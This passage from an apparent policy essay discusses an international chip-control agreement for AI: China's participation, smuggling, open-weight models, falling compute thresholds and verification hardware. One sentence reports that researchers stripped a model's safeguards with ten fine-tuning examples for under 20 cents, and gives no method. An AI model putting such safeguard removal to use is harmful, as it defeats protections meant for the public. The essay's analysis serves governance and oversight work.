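Belfield expects the agency to start with American allies and without China, because of general rivalry, Chinese anger at the export controls and Western fear of espionage. But Belfield argues that the present controls deny China access to chips whatever it does, whereas the Secure Chips Agreement would give it a way to regain access. That offer was more attractive in 2024. Beijing has since restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to protect its own chipmakers, so access to American chips may no longer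 be much of a reward.

O'Keefe accepts that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the plan unless China joined. Chinese leaders might still join to be sure that American laboratories were obeying the same limits. That would require the United States to limit its own laboratories, and it would require hardware that both sides trusted, such as the paired processors that Aarne and Petrie describe.

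American chip policy also suggests that conditions on chip access tend to shift from safety to money. Washington asked for investment in its March 2026 draft, and the H200 sales came with a 25 per cent payment. Officials bargaining with one buyer at a time will tend to prefer investment because the seller's government gets all of its benefit, while the benefit of a safer model is spread around the world.

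Letting assessors who publish their criteria make the decision should help, but only if a certificate entitles a country to chips without further permission. If American officials still had to approve each sale, they could add conditions then. Trager and colleagues discuss giving powerful states extra votes or permanent seats to persuade them to take part, and warn that consensus decisions also tend to favour these states. Any of these arrangements would make it easier for a powerful member to arrange an exception for a friendly country, as the United States did for India in 2008.

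Gomes argues that exclusion makes AI harder to supervise because it pushes demand towards smugglers, offshore cloud companies and open-weight models. American prosecutors broke up one network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about eight months. At $30,000 each, that is around 5,300 chips, or about 15 per cent of the number G42 was licensed to receive in November 2025. Smuggling on that scale would matter a good deal to a company running models, but much less to one training frontier models. Chip controls also do little about models already in circulation. Gomes cites researchers who removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples for less than 20 cents.

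Gomes would prefer to let developers release weights widely and to put the safeguards in the chips, which would check compliance wherever a model ran. Engineers have yet to develop much of that hardware. A second-best option in the same paper keeps the restrictions but offers excluded users a supervised alternative, such as subsidised access to monitored cloud computing. This fits well with O'Keefe's benefit-sharing. It would not attract people who want to avoid supervision, but most excluded users probably just want computing power. For released models, the useful time to apply a safety rule is before the developer publishes the weights, while it still depends on a large cluster.

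### Better algorithms and the time limit on chip control

Any proposal that counts computing operations faces the problem that developers learn to do more with fewer. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years, below the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Developers can also lower the count by training a model on another model's answers or by splitting the work among sites that report separately.

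Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that experts lower the limit whenever broad tests of ability show that a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. This could work for a while, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the rules and require registration of chip quantities once too small to matter. Political opposition would grow with the number of people affected.

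A partial reply is that companies with the most chips can use the same improvements, so the strongest models should still come from the largest clusters. A rule on large clusters would then still cover each new generation of models first, giving governments some time to prepare before developers could reproduce its abilities with fewer chips. They would have less time if improvement were faster, and Belfield acknowledges that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms advanced quickly or developers learned to train across scattered sites.

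Chips with trustworthy meters would take years to develop and spread. Until then, a safety agreement would have to rely on company records, power readings, timed signals and inspectors, all of which work best in countries that are willing to be inspected.
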